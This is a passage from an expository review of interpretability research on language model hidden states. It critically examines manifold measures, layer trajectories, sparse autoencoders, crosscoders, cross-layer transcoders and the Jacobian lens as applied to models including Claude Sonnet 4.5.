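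Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, made the opposite choice about the last layer. They asked Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models general questions and let them write up to 15,000 tokens. Each layer gave a series of hidden states, one for every token the model wrote. Ma and colleagues estimated the dimension of each series and a quantity called information volume:

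V = ½ · log det(I + (d/T) · ZZᵀ)

Z contains the hidden states minus their average, T is the number of tokens, and d is the width of the model. The volume is large when the hidden states spread widely in many directions.

The dimension fell from the lower layers to the upper ones, often to below ten, while the volume rose. The mid-layer peaks in intrinsic dimension described earlier came from comparing different prompts, whereas these estimates come from comparing tokens within one response. Ma and colleagues interpret the change as later layers removing noise and strengthening relevant information. But doubling the length of every vector would add about 0.69 to the volume for each direction with a large spread, without adding any information. Hidden states often get longer with depth, and they didn't correct for length, so the added length might explain much of the rise in volume.

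To compare models, they used the dimension D and volume V at the last layer, together with the dimension of the vocabulary embeddings:

score = log(embedding dimension) · V / e^(0.1 · D)

This score had a rank correlation above 0.9 with published results on every reasoning benchmark they tried. But the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models usually have a greater width d, which raises V directly, so the score could partly measure model size. One of their controls is also hard to interpret. They report that shuffling the order of the tokens in a response did not reproduce the compact manifolds, but neither the dimension nor the volume depends on order, so shuffling the saved hidden states should leave both unchanged.

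The last layer is also an odd choice for studying how reasoning develops from token to token, because later tokens can't attend to its output. Ma and colleagues had measurements from every layer, so they could have compared models at an earlier layer, whose output later tokens can attend to.

### The path through the layers

Another proposal is to study the path from the bottom layer to the top. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls this a "vertical" trajectory, which follows one token through the layers in a single pass. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025), Sarfati, Liu, Boullé and Earls followed the hidden states of many separate prompts through the layers and found that the paths stayed near a curved, low-dimensional manifold. An equation with a few parameters, combining predictable movement with random noise, described the paths well. On this view, the layers are one object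 because a common rule describes the whole collection of paths, even if it can't predict exactly where one prompt will go.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before the attention step and again before the MLP step of every layer, which gave 64 points for each of 1,000 texts. They then correlated each of the 4,096 coordinates at one point with the same coordinate at the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. The distance between successive points also grew, most sharply in the last third of the model.

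The correlations are evidence that neighbouring layers share coordinates. But small updates are enough to produce high correlations between neighbours, as with the linearity scores of Razzhigaev and colleagues, and those updates can still add up to a large change between distant layers.

When Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate against its rate of change, the paths made an average of 10.7 turns over the depth of the model. When they shuffled the layers, the average was about zero. They compare the turns to unstable periodic orbits. But any value that rises and falls smoothly makes loops when plotted against its rate of change, because it increases when the rate is positive and decreases when the rate is negative. The turns therefore show only that the coordinates fluctuate with depth.

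They also reduced the hidden states to two dimensions, moved the path to different points in this plane and ran the remaining layers. They report that the path tended to correct itself in the lower layers, as if drawn to an attractor. But to move the path, they replaced all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state with a vector rebuilt from only two. This removed nearly everything specific to the prompt, so a return to the usual path in two dimensions wouldn't show that the model had recovered the lost information.

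Terms such as "orbit" and "attractor" usually describe a system that follows the same rule at every step. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so layers 5 and 20 would change the same vector differently. Predicting the next hidden state therefore requires the layer number as well as the current vector, and usually the hidden states at earlier positions too. The hidden states at one position are ordered by layer, but they don't form a self-contained dynamical system.

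### Whether one layer forms a manifold at all

All these proposals would need some revision if the hidden states at a single layer don't form a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang raised this problem in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which examines the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. If points are spread evenly on a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the number within a short distance r of any given point should grow roughly as r^d, so plotting the logarithm of this number against the logarithm of r should give a straight line with slope d.

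The test by Robinson and colleagues allows for a more general structure, a fibre bundle, whose dimension can look higher close up than from further away. The surface of a cable, for example, is two-dimensional to an ant, which can walk along it or around it, but the cable looks one-dimensional from across the street. In a fibre bundle, the slope may fall as the distance grows, but it shouldn't rise. Robinson and colleagues found violations of this condition around many tokens in several open models. A violation at one token is evidence of an irregularity near it, but passing the test doesn't prove that the region is smooth.

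This is a serious objection to describing the whole embedding space as a smooth surface. The dimension that Ma and colleagues estimated for the vocabulary embeddings doesn't resolve it, because an average over tokens may hide irregularities around individual ones. After the first layer, a hidden state also depends on the surrounding text, so conclusions about later layers would require repeating the test on their hidden states.

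Some researchers make a weaker claim that is less vulnerable to the test. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which follows hidden states from sentence to sentence, uses a 40-dimensional "manifold" that captures only about half of the variation. It presents this manifold as a practical approximation and doesn't claim that the hidden states are strictly confined to it. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly assumes a manifold and requires a small number of directions to explain over 85% of the variation. This requirement checks whether the points lie near a flat subspace, which a branching or irregular cloud could satisfy as easily as a smooth surface.

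The claim about the curves in Haiku and Llama is also weaker. The curves pass through averages for different values of one quantity, and one can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of averages. These curves are convincing because nearby points represent similar values and moving along a curve changes the output in an orderly way. Both can be true even if the full set of hidden states at that layer is highly irregular.

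### How to choose a layer

The researchers' choices amount to five rules, each with its own assumption about what a state is.

| Rule | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best readout | The state is where a quantity is easiest to extract | The model may not use the information there |
| Largest causal effect | The state is where an edit most changes the output | The result depends on the edit, the token and the output measured |
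| Final layer | The state is what determines the next token | It can miss information that matters only for later tokens |
| Pooled layers | The state is everything in the column, wherever it is | It can hide where the information is and give some layers more weight |
| Whole path | The state is how the vector changes with depth | It can mistake the effects of addition for a meaningful pattern |

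Chance can also inflate the score of the best readout. If 32 layers were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about two points above the average. Neighbouring layers tend to vary together, so this effect would be smaller in practice, but researchers still need to choose the layer on one set of data and test it on another.

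The layer where a probe works best can differ from the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. In the object-counting image models described at the start, probes could easily read the count in the final layers, where swapping the objects' vectors had no effect. Conversely, if a layer uses information in a form that a linear probe can't extract, a causal test would identify that layer even though the probe ranked it low.

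The final layer and the joined layers give different results when the model needs information later but not for the next token. In RRXOR, for example, a linear map could recover a belief from the joined layers but not from the last layer alone. Joining the layers also differs from studying the path through them, although both use the same vectors. Reordering the layers wouldn't affect how well a linear classifier trained on the joined vector performs, but it would change the distances between successive layers.

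Different ways of analyzing Haiku's line breaks could give very different answers. The best readout of the character count would probably come from one of the first few layers, where the count becomes sharper from layer to layer. Patching the count should also work best there, before the heads that detect the end of the line have used it. After that, edits to the count might have no effect even if it could still be read. The final layer would mainly show whether Haiku is about to break the line. A pooled vector could reveal the count, the characters remaining and the decision together, but only a layer-by-layer analysis would show that the model computes them in that order.

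## Whether the same features persist from layer to layer

The quantities that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks change with depth, but this is evidence from only one task. To learn whether features in general last for a few layers or for most of a model's depth, researchers need a way to find features without specifying them in advance.

### One dictionary for each layer

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It starts from the idea that a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features' directions then have to overlap, but one may still be able to separate them if only a few features apply to any one token. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

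z = ReLU(E · h + b)

reconstruction of h = D · z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the activation of one *latent*, and the matching column of D is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents. A latent that is active only on the names of US states, for example, probably stands for a feature of the model.

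*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

Researchers normally train a separate SAE at each layer, so if a feature stays in the residual stream for several layers, each layer's SAE has to learn the same direction again. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give an example with five consecutive layers. Two features are present at all five, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features. Matching the copies afterwards is difficult, partly because SAE training involves randomness.

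### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the hidden states of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They mainly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A latent in this SAE has the same direction at every layer, so it can stay active from layer to layer only if the feature persists and the layers represent it in the same direction.

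For a given token, a latent was usually active at only one layer, but that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

To measure this, they treated a latent's activations as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 15 for another. The variance is zero for each token and 25 for the two together. If the latent were equally active at layers 5 to 15 for both tokens, the variance would be 10 for each token and 10 for the two together. In the trained SAEs, the variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of the variance for the same latent over many tokens. Over ten million tokens, a typical latent's variance was 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents were active across much of the model's depth.

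The 54 to 88% figure broadly rose with model size. Lawson and colleagues also measured the share of layers at which a latent was active on at least 0.1% of tokens, but this share did not rise with size. The two measures can show different trends because variance depends on how far apart the active layers are as well as how many there are. A latent active at layers 0 and 5, for example, has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

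A latent might switch off even though its direction is still in the stream. The SAE keeps only the 32 largest activations for each hidden state, so a latent that falls from 30th to 33rd place counts as inactive. A feature whose direction changes with depth would also need different latents at different layers. To test this second explanation, Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens's translators to the hidden states before training the SAE. This should have brought the layers' coordinates closer together, but plots of the latents showed only a modest increase in activity across layers. The variance over many tokens actually fell to around 40% of the total. Changing directions therefore don't seem to be the main reason, although the translators only have to preserve the next-token prediction, so they may leave other features misaligned.

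### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the *crosscoder* to follow a feature even when its direction changes. It takes in a token's hidden states from all the layers at once and produces a single set of activations:

z = ReLU(E(1) · h(1) + E(2) · h(2) + … + E(L) · h(L) + b)

reconstruction of h(l) = D(l) · z + c(l)

Each latent has one activation per token but a separate direction at every layer, given by its column in D(l). The length of that column is the latent's *decoder norm* at layer l. Training minimises the reconstruction error at all layers plus a penalty on each latent, equal to its activation times the sum of its decoder norms across layers. A crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same at two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs between them.

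In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, though it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The layers must therefore contain a good deal of linearly related structure. Some of this is inevitable because each hidden state includes the previous one.

Lindsey and colleagues then found that most latents' decoder norms peaked at a particular layer and declined on either side, sometimes suddenly but more often gradually. Many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers. When the researchers limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved steadily as the window widened, so no particular span seemed typical.

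The directions were more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted considerably, even across layers where the norm stayed high. A feature's direction stays the same unless later layers change it. An MLP can turn it by writing the same feature along a new axis. For example, if a feature lies along (1, 0) and an MLP responds by adding (0, 1), the stream contains (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the original direction. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Many latents appeared in both places, but their two directions were only weakly related.

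Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally in training. Because the norms of hidden states often grow with depth, a feature that stayed the same size in the residual stream would appear to fade after this rescaling.

Crosscoders can also reconstruct some layers much better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested one on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The paper replaced one layer's MLP activations at a time with their reconstructions and measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction survived. Over 90% survived at the first layer but only 13% at the last. The crosscoder was small, with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, but a latent's norm at a late layer means little if the reconstruction there is this poor.

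### Built jointly or amplified

A decoder norm that grows over several layers could mean that those layers build the feature together, which Lindsey and colleagues call *cross-layer superposition*. In that case, each layer's MLP computes part of the feature from the same earlier information, as if the layers were one larger MLP. Alternatively, the model might form the whole feature at one layer and strengthen it at later ones. Lindsey and colleagues say their results fit both explanations.

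Removing the feature from the residual stream just after it first appears would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the layers work in parallel, the later ones should still add their parts. If the later layers amplify the feature, their contributions should mostly disappear, because there is nothing left to amplify. This test requires more than a crosscoder, which only describes hidden states the model has already produced.

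Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that features may instead form abruptly, but at different depths for different tokens. Suppose a feature appears at full strength at layer 5 for half of its tokens and at layer 10 for the rest. A crosscoder latent has one decoder norm per layer, shared across all tokens, so the best fit is about half strength at layers 5 to 9 and full strength from layer 10. This would look like gradual growth even though the feature formed abruptly for every token.

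### Where the latents get their activations

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that decoder norms make latents look more widely spread across layers than they are. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and compared two measures. *Norm coherence* is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them. *Functional coherence* applies the same formula to the changes in the latent's activation after zeroing each layer's input to the crosscoder in turn. Both range from 1, when only one layer contributes, to the number of layers, when all contribute equally.

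Take a latent in a four-layer crosscoder whose activation is normally 10:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Sum divided by largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Activation without this layer | 9 | 2 | 8 | 9 | |
| Relative change | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The feature's activation comes mostly from layer 2, so its functional coherence is only 1.5, although its norm coherence of 3.6 out of 4 makes it seem to span the whole stack.

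The real crosscoders showed the same contrast. In Pythia 410M, average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, while average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers.

This conclusion doesn't follow for the model's own features, because functional coherence depends on the crosscoder's encoder, which computes the activations, while norm coherence depends on its decoder, which has to reconstruct every layer. Suppose a feature marking digits is equally clear at all eight layers. The encoder can detect it from one layer, since the other seven add nothing new, but the decoder still has to include it in all eight reconstructions. If the encoder does use only one layer, functional coherence would be 1 and norm coherence 8, even though the feature is present at every layer.

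High norm coherence isn't conclusive either. Demou and colleagues trained their crosscoders without the original design's penalty on decoder norms, so latents weren't penalized for contributing to extra layers. A large norm at a layer also shows only that something there varies with the latent's activation, and that might be a different feature that tends to occur on the same tokens.

### Training latents to use more layers

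Demou and colleagues propose two changes to the crosscoder and call the result an *fmxcoder*, short for factorized masked crosscoder. Factorization builds the weights for all latents and layers from a smaller set of shared components, so adjusting a latent at one layer also affects it at others. Masking replaces each layer's input with zeros 5% of the time during training, while the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. A latent that depends on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is masked.

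Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4, but neither worked alone. To test whether the latents were useful, Demou and colleagues picked the one latent that best separated the classes in each of six text-classification tasks, such as identifying the language or topic. The table gives the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

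| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorization only | Factorization and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

All of the improvement came from factorization, and adding masking lowered the score in every model. Factorization alone left functional coherence at about 2, so the latents that drew on more layers did not do best on these tasks. Factorization also cut the reconstruction error by roughly 30 to 50%, and masking raised it only slightly.

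There is some evidence that latents with high functional coherence are more meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, example latents with scores near 7 were active on US states and cities or on words for negative emotions, while those with a score of 1 were active on digits or closing brackets. Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate the latents, and it judged 3 to 13 times as many to have a coherent meaning in the fmxcoders as in the standard crosscoders. But this comparison used only the version with both changes, so it can't show whether masking helped. The number of latents that only tracked surface patterns also rose in three of the four models.

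The increase from 2 to 4 reflects a change in the tool, since the language model was the same throughout and masking directly encourages latents to draw on several layers. Reconstruction error rose very little, though, so several layers must contain much of the same information in a form that a linear encoder can extract. This supports the idea that the middle layers share information, and perhaps features, but it doesn't show that they build those features jointly. An encoder could also find a feature at several layers if later layers only amplified it or left it in the stream.

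### Shortening the chains in circuit diagrams

Repeated features also complicate diagrams of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Researchers often build these diagrams with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a feature that persists appears as a chain of latents, each activating the next. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a latent takes its activation from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones, so one latent can replace the chain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder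 reduced to features at layer 1.

The shorter cross-layer diagram can leave out real steps. With separate transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer diagram showed none of this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logic network whose workings are known. In that network, cross-layer transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. A single latent that covers many layers may therefore stand for one persistent feature or for several features that the model computes from one another.

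## The middle layers of Claude under the Jacobian lens

At every layer, the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, disposes the model to say that token now or later. Each direction is tied to a token from the start, whereas researchers have to work out afterwards what a crosscoder's latents stand for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). They concluded that the model uses a band of middle layers to hold concepts it can report and reason with. If so, those layers are an obvious candidate for the model's state.

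### From one Jacobian to an average

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If one changes a hidden state very slightly and runs the rest of the model, the final hidden states change too. The Jacobian records how much each number in a final hidden state changes per unit of change in each number of the earlier one.

A single Jacobian applies only to one prompt and one pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over all starting positions t, and over every target position t′ from t onwards:

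J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

lens scores at layer l = W · Norm(J(l) · h(l))

W is the unembedding, as before. If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each row of W · J(l) is the *J-lens vector* of one token at that layer. (For Sonnet 4.5, they took the slopes up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

Averaging over prompts separates a model's general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one context. Suppose moving a hidden state along some direction always raises the later score for "spider" by 1. It also raises the score for the answer to the current prompt's question about spiders by 3, but doesn't affect the answers to other prompts. Over ten prompts with different answers, the average effect is still 1 for "spider" but only 0.3 for each answer.

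| Word | Effect in a prompt about legs | Effect in a prompt about food | Average over ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| eight | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| flies | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

The Jacobian for the first prompt would label this direction "eight", while the average Jacobian labels it "spider". Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to recover unspoken concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses, and using more texts improved the results modestly.

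For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden state's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

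*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, tried a similar prompt on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a lens trained to predict the output can skip the steps that lead to it. On a question where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". This supports the earlier concern that a tuned-lens translator might perform some of the later layers' computation.

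Each layer has its own *J-space*, the set of vectors one can build by adding up a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. A hidden state's J-space component is the nearest such vector, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into a *sensory* band, a *workspace* band and a *motor* band, with boundaries at about L38 and L92. The names come from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

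L38 and L92 are percentages of depth, not layer numbers. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so the samples are about 4.2 points apart and L38 is 37.5% rounded up. The previous sample is L33, so the change could begin anywhere between the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also gives the range as about 38 to 92% of depth, although it mistakenly calls these layers the "J-space".

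Five measures support the division:

| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of J-lens vectors between layers (CKA) | One block of similar layers | A long second block | A small third block |
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
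| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve, which random scores would roughly follow, and high when a few words score far above the rest. Persistence compares how often the same word scores highest at nearby positions with how often this happens after shuffling the positions.

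CKA, which usually compares hidden states, here compares the layout of the vocabulary. At each layer, one subtracts the average J-lens vector from all the others and takes the inner product of every pair. This gives a table showing, for example, how close "cat" is to "dog" and to "seven". With K and M for the tables at two layers,

CKA = sum of K(i, j) · M(i, j) / √(sum of K(i, j)² × sum of M(i, j)²)

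As before, CKA ignores rotation, so a block of high scores doesn't show that its layers share coordinates.

Another measurement suggests that the coordinates change within the workspace band. The logit lens uses the same direction for a word at every layer. The average cosine between this direction and the word's J-lens vector rises from near zero at about 38% depth to around 0.7 at about 58%. The typical J-lens vector therefore starts nearly perpendicular to the logit-lens direction and ends about 45 degrees from it, so it must turn by roughly 45 degrees or more.

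The boundaries may also be less sharp than they look. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper, and the change was more gradual in some other models.

A bigger problem is that all five measures depend on J(l). If the averaged Jacobian is inaccurate in early layers, all five could change together at the depth where it becomes accurate. The other lenses don't help rule this out, because none of them gives meaningful readouts in the first third of the model. In those layers, the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity, and the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens only because it adds a constant shift that doesn't depend on the input.

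### Mixing two countries

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a measure that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1 in each of the 640 combinations. At every layer, they measured how far the hidden state at the mixed token had moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. With g(α) for this hidden state,

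share = (g(α) − g(0)) · (g(1) − g(0)) / |g(1) − g(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by definition, so only its values for mixtures of the two are informative. In early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% depth onward, it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold and then jumped to near 1.

They measured the sharpness of this jump by how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A perfectly proportional response would require a change of 0.8, and a perfect switch almost none. The required change fell steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so the switch-like response develops over about a fifth of the model's depth.

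For the most ambiguous mixture of each pair of countries, an average share of 0.5 could mean that every sentence gives 0.5, or that half give 0 and half give 1. In early layers, most sentences gave values near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space component gave values near 0 or 1 for most sentences, but the rest of the hidden state still gave many values near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, the values for both had split into groups near 0 and 1.

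This is the best evidence that something changes in the model itself at around 38% depth. The main measure uses only the model's own hidden states, so a lens that fails in early layers couldn't have produced the result. It also shows that the layers differ in the information one can easily extract. Early layers preserve the proportions of the mixture, whereas later ones mostly preserve which country won. (The injectivity theorem doesn't guarantee that the exact proportions survive, because it applies to real prompts and a mixed embedding isn't a token.)

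But a sharp switch doesn't show that the later layers form a workspace. Mixed embeddings never occur in training, so the model's layers may just be moving an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one. The share also doesn't measure movement at right angles to the line between the two countries, where the model might represent something like "a country, but unclear which".

### What the readout can hold

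To estimate how many words the J-space holds at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another improved the reconstruction less than it would have with random directions. The median was about 25 vectors in the workspace band and near zero in the first third of the model. At five workspace layers, the vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than an equal number of random directions did.

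Twenty-five vectors may stand for fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of the animal words soon ranked among the lens's top 25 at some layer of the band, including many that the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category through its members. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at some layer at any given point in the list, and only one or two were at any single layer. Different layers therefore hold different words, so no single layer contains everything the lens can find in the band.

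The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. If the model represents photosynthesis, for instance, the lens can at best show "phot". Its output is also an unstructured list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together with no indication of how they are related.

The lens may miss content in early layers too. Gurnee and colleagues say that these layers might have no content the model could put into words, or might have such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't decode. The country experiment doesn't show which is true, because a layer that responds smoothly to a mixture could still represent a country in a way the model could put into words.

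### Two mathematical accounts

Two later papers analyse what the averaging does. In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argued that the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future final hidden states. If the hidden states h follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and f(h) is the average future result, then

average slope of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

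The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line through the data. Whether the average slope equals this fitted slope depends on the distribution of h. For example, the function f(h) = h³ has slope 3h² at each point. If h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the fitted slope are both 3. If h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the fitted slope is 1 because f(h) equals h at both points.

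Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-linearity and from non-Gaussian hidden states were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. This is a reason to suspect that the lens makes the sensory band look emptier than it is.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. When they kept only the largest 20% of pairs, the lens found the right intermediate concept at an average of 22.1 layer-and-position combinations, up from 18.7. Dropping the rest didn't help with multi-step questions, and they describe the work as unfinished.

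The Gaussian argument probably doesn't describe Claude very well. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens to name longer words by fitting linear predictors. By the same formula, this lens should resemble the J-lens, but it sometimes jumped to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Other differences between the two methods may contribute, but average slopes and fitted slopes don't seem interchangeable in practice.

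In October, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, rejected the Gaussian assumption, because a few coordinates in transformers' hidden states take extreme values. They describe which directions survive the averaging instead. For a direction v of length 1,

length of J · v = a × ρ(positions) × ρ(contexts)

Here a is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later positions and across contexts. If a direction has an effect of +5 in half of all contexts and −5 in the other half, its average effect is zero, which is smaller than that of a direction with an effect of +1 everywhere.

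The formula doesn't include how much the hidden states vary along v, so the lens can favour directions that account for very little variance. The 10% figure is therefore unsurprising. The preference for consistent effects across positions may also explain some of the persistence in the workspace band. But the researchers use the same averaging at every layer, so this preference alone doesn't explain why persistence rises at about 38% depth.

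Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on small transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, like those in the belief-state experiments. When they gave three hidden variables different degrees of persistence, the lens ranked them in the predicted order. In four open language models, the J-lens's leading directions also had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. They tested only one layer of each language model, about halfway up, so they can't say whether the three bands are real. They take no position on whether the directions form a global workspace.

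### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, with a negligible difference at the remaining layer. Fitting the GPT-2 Small lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead.

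These results show that the J-lens isn't a better general-purpose predictor, but Gurnee and colleagues had already found the same weakness at next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5. The replication didn't test whether the lens could recover unspoken intermediate concepts, or whether swapping them changed the model's answers. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less to correct.

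The replication leaves open whether small models have a comparable workspace. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and say they don't know how the structure depends on model size. Gemma's "spiders" are only one example, but they suggest the lens can recover intermediate concepts in a model with 4 billion parameters.

### The reportable part of the state

Even if the middle band is special, the evidence suggests that it contains the reportable part of the model's state, not all of it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a newer Claude model the line-break task that earlier showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. The model continued fixed-width text and broke the lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers as it did this. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors of counts in the forties with those of counts in the sixties,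 the line breaks didn't move.

When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently had some form of the count both when breaking lines and when answering, but the count entered the J-space only when the model was asked about it. The count used for line breaks determines the next token, so a definition of the state would be incomplete without it.

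The same split appeared with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish therefore doesn't depend on the representation it uses to say which language it is reading.

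The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. The J-space seems to matter most when the model has to work out a concept and then use it for something else.

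The J-space is also only a small part of the hidden states in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two components, the J-space component had 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping this component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. This is strong evidence that the J-space has a special role in reporting, but weaker evidence about its role in the model's other tasks.

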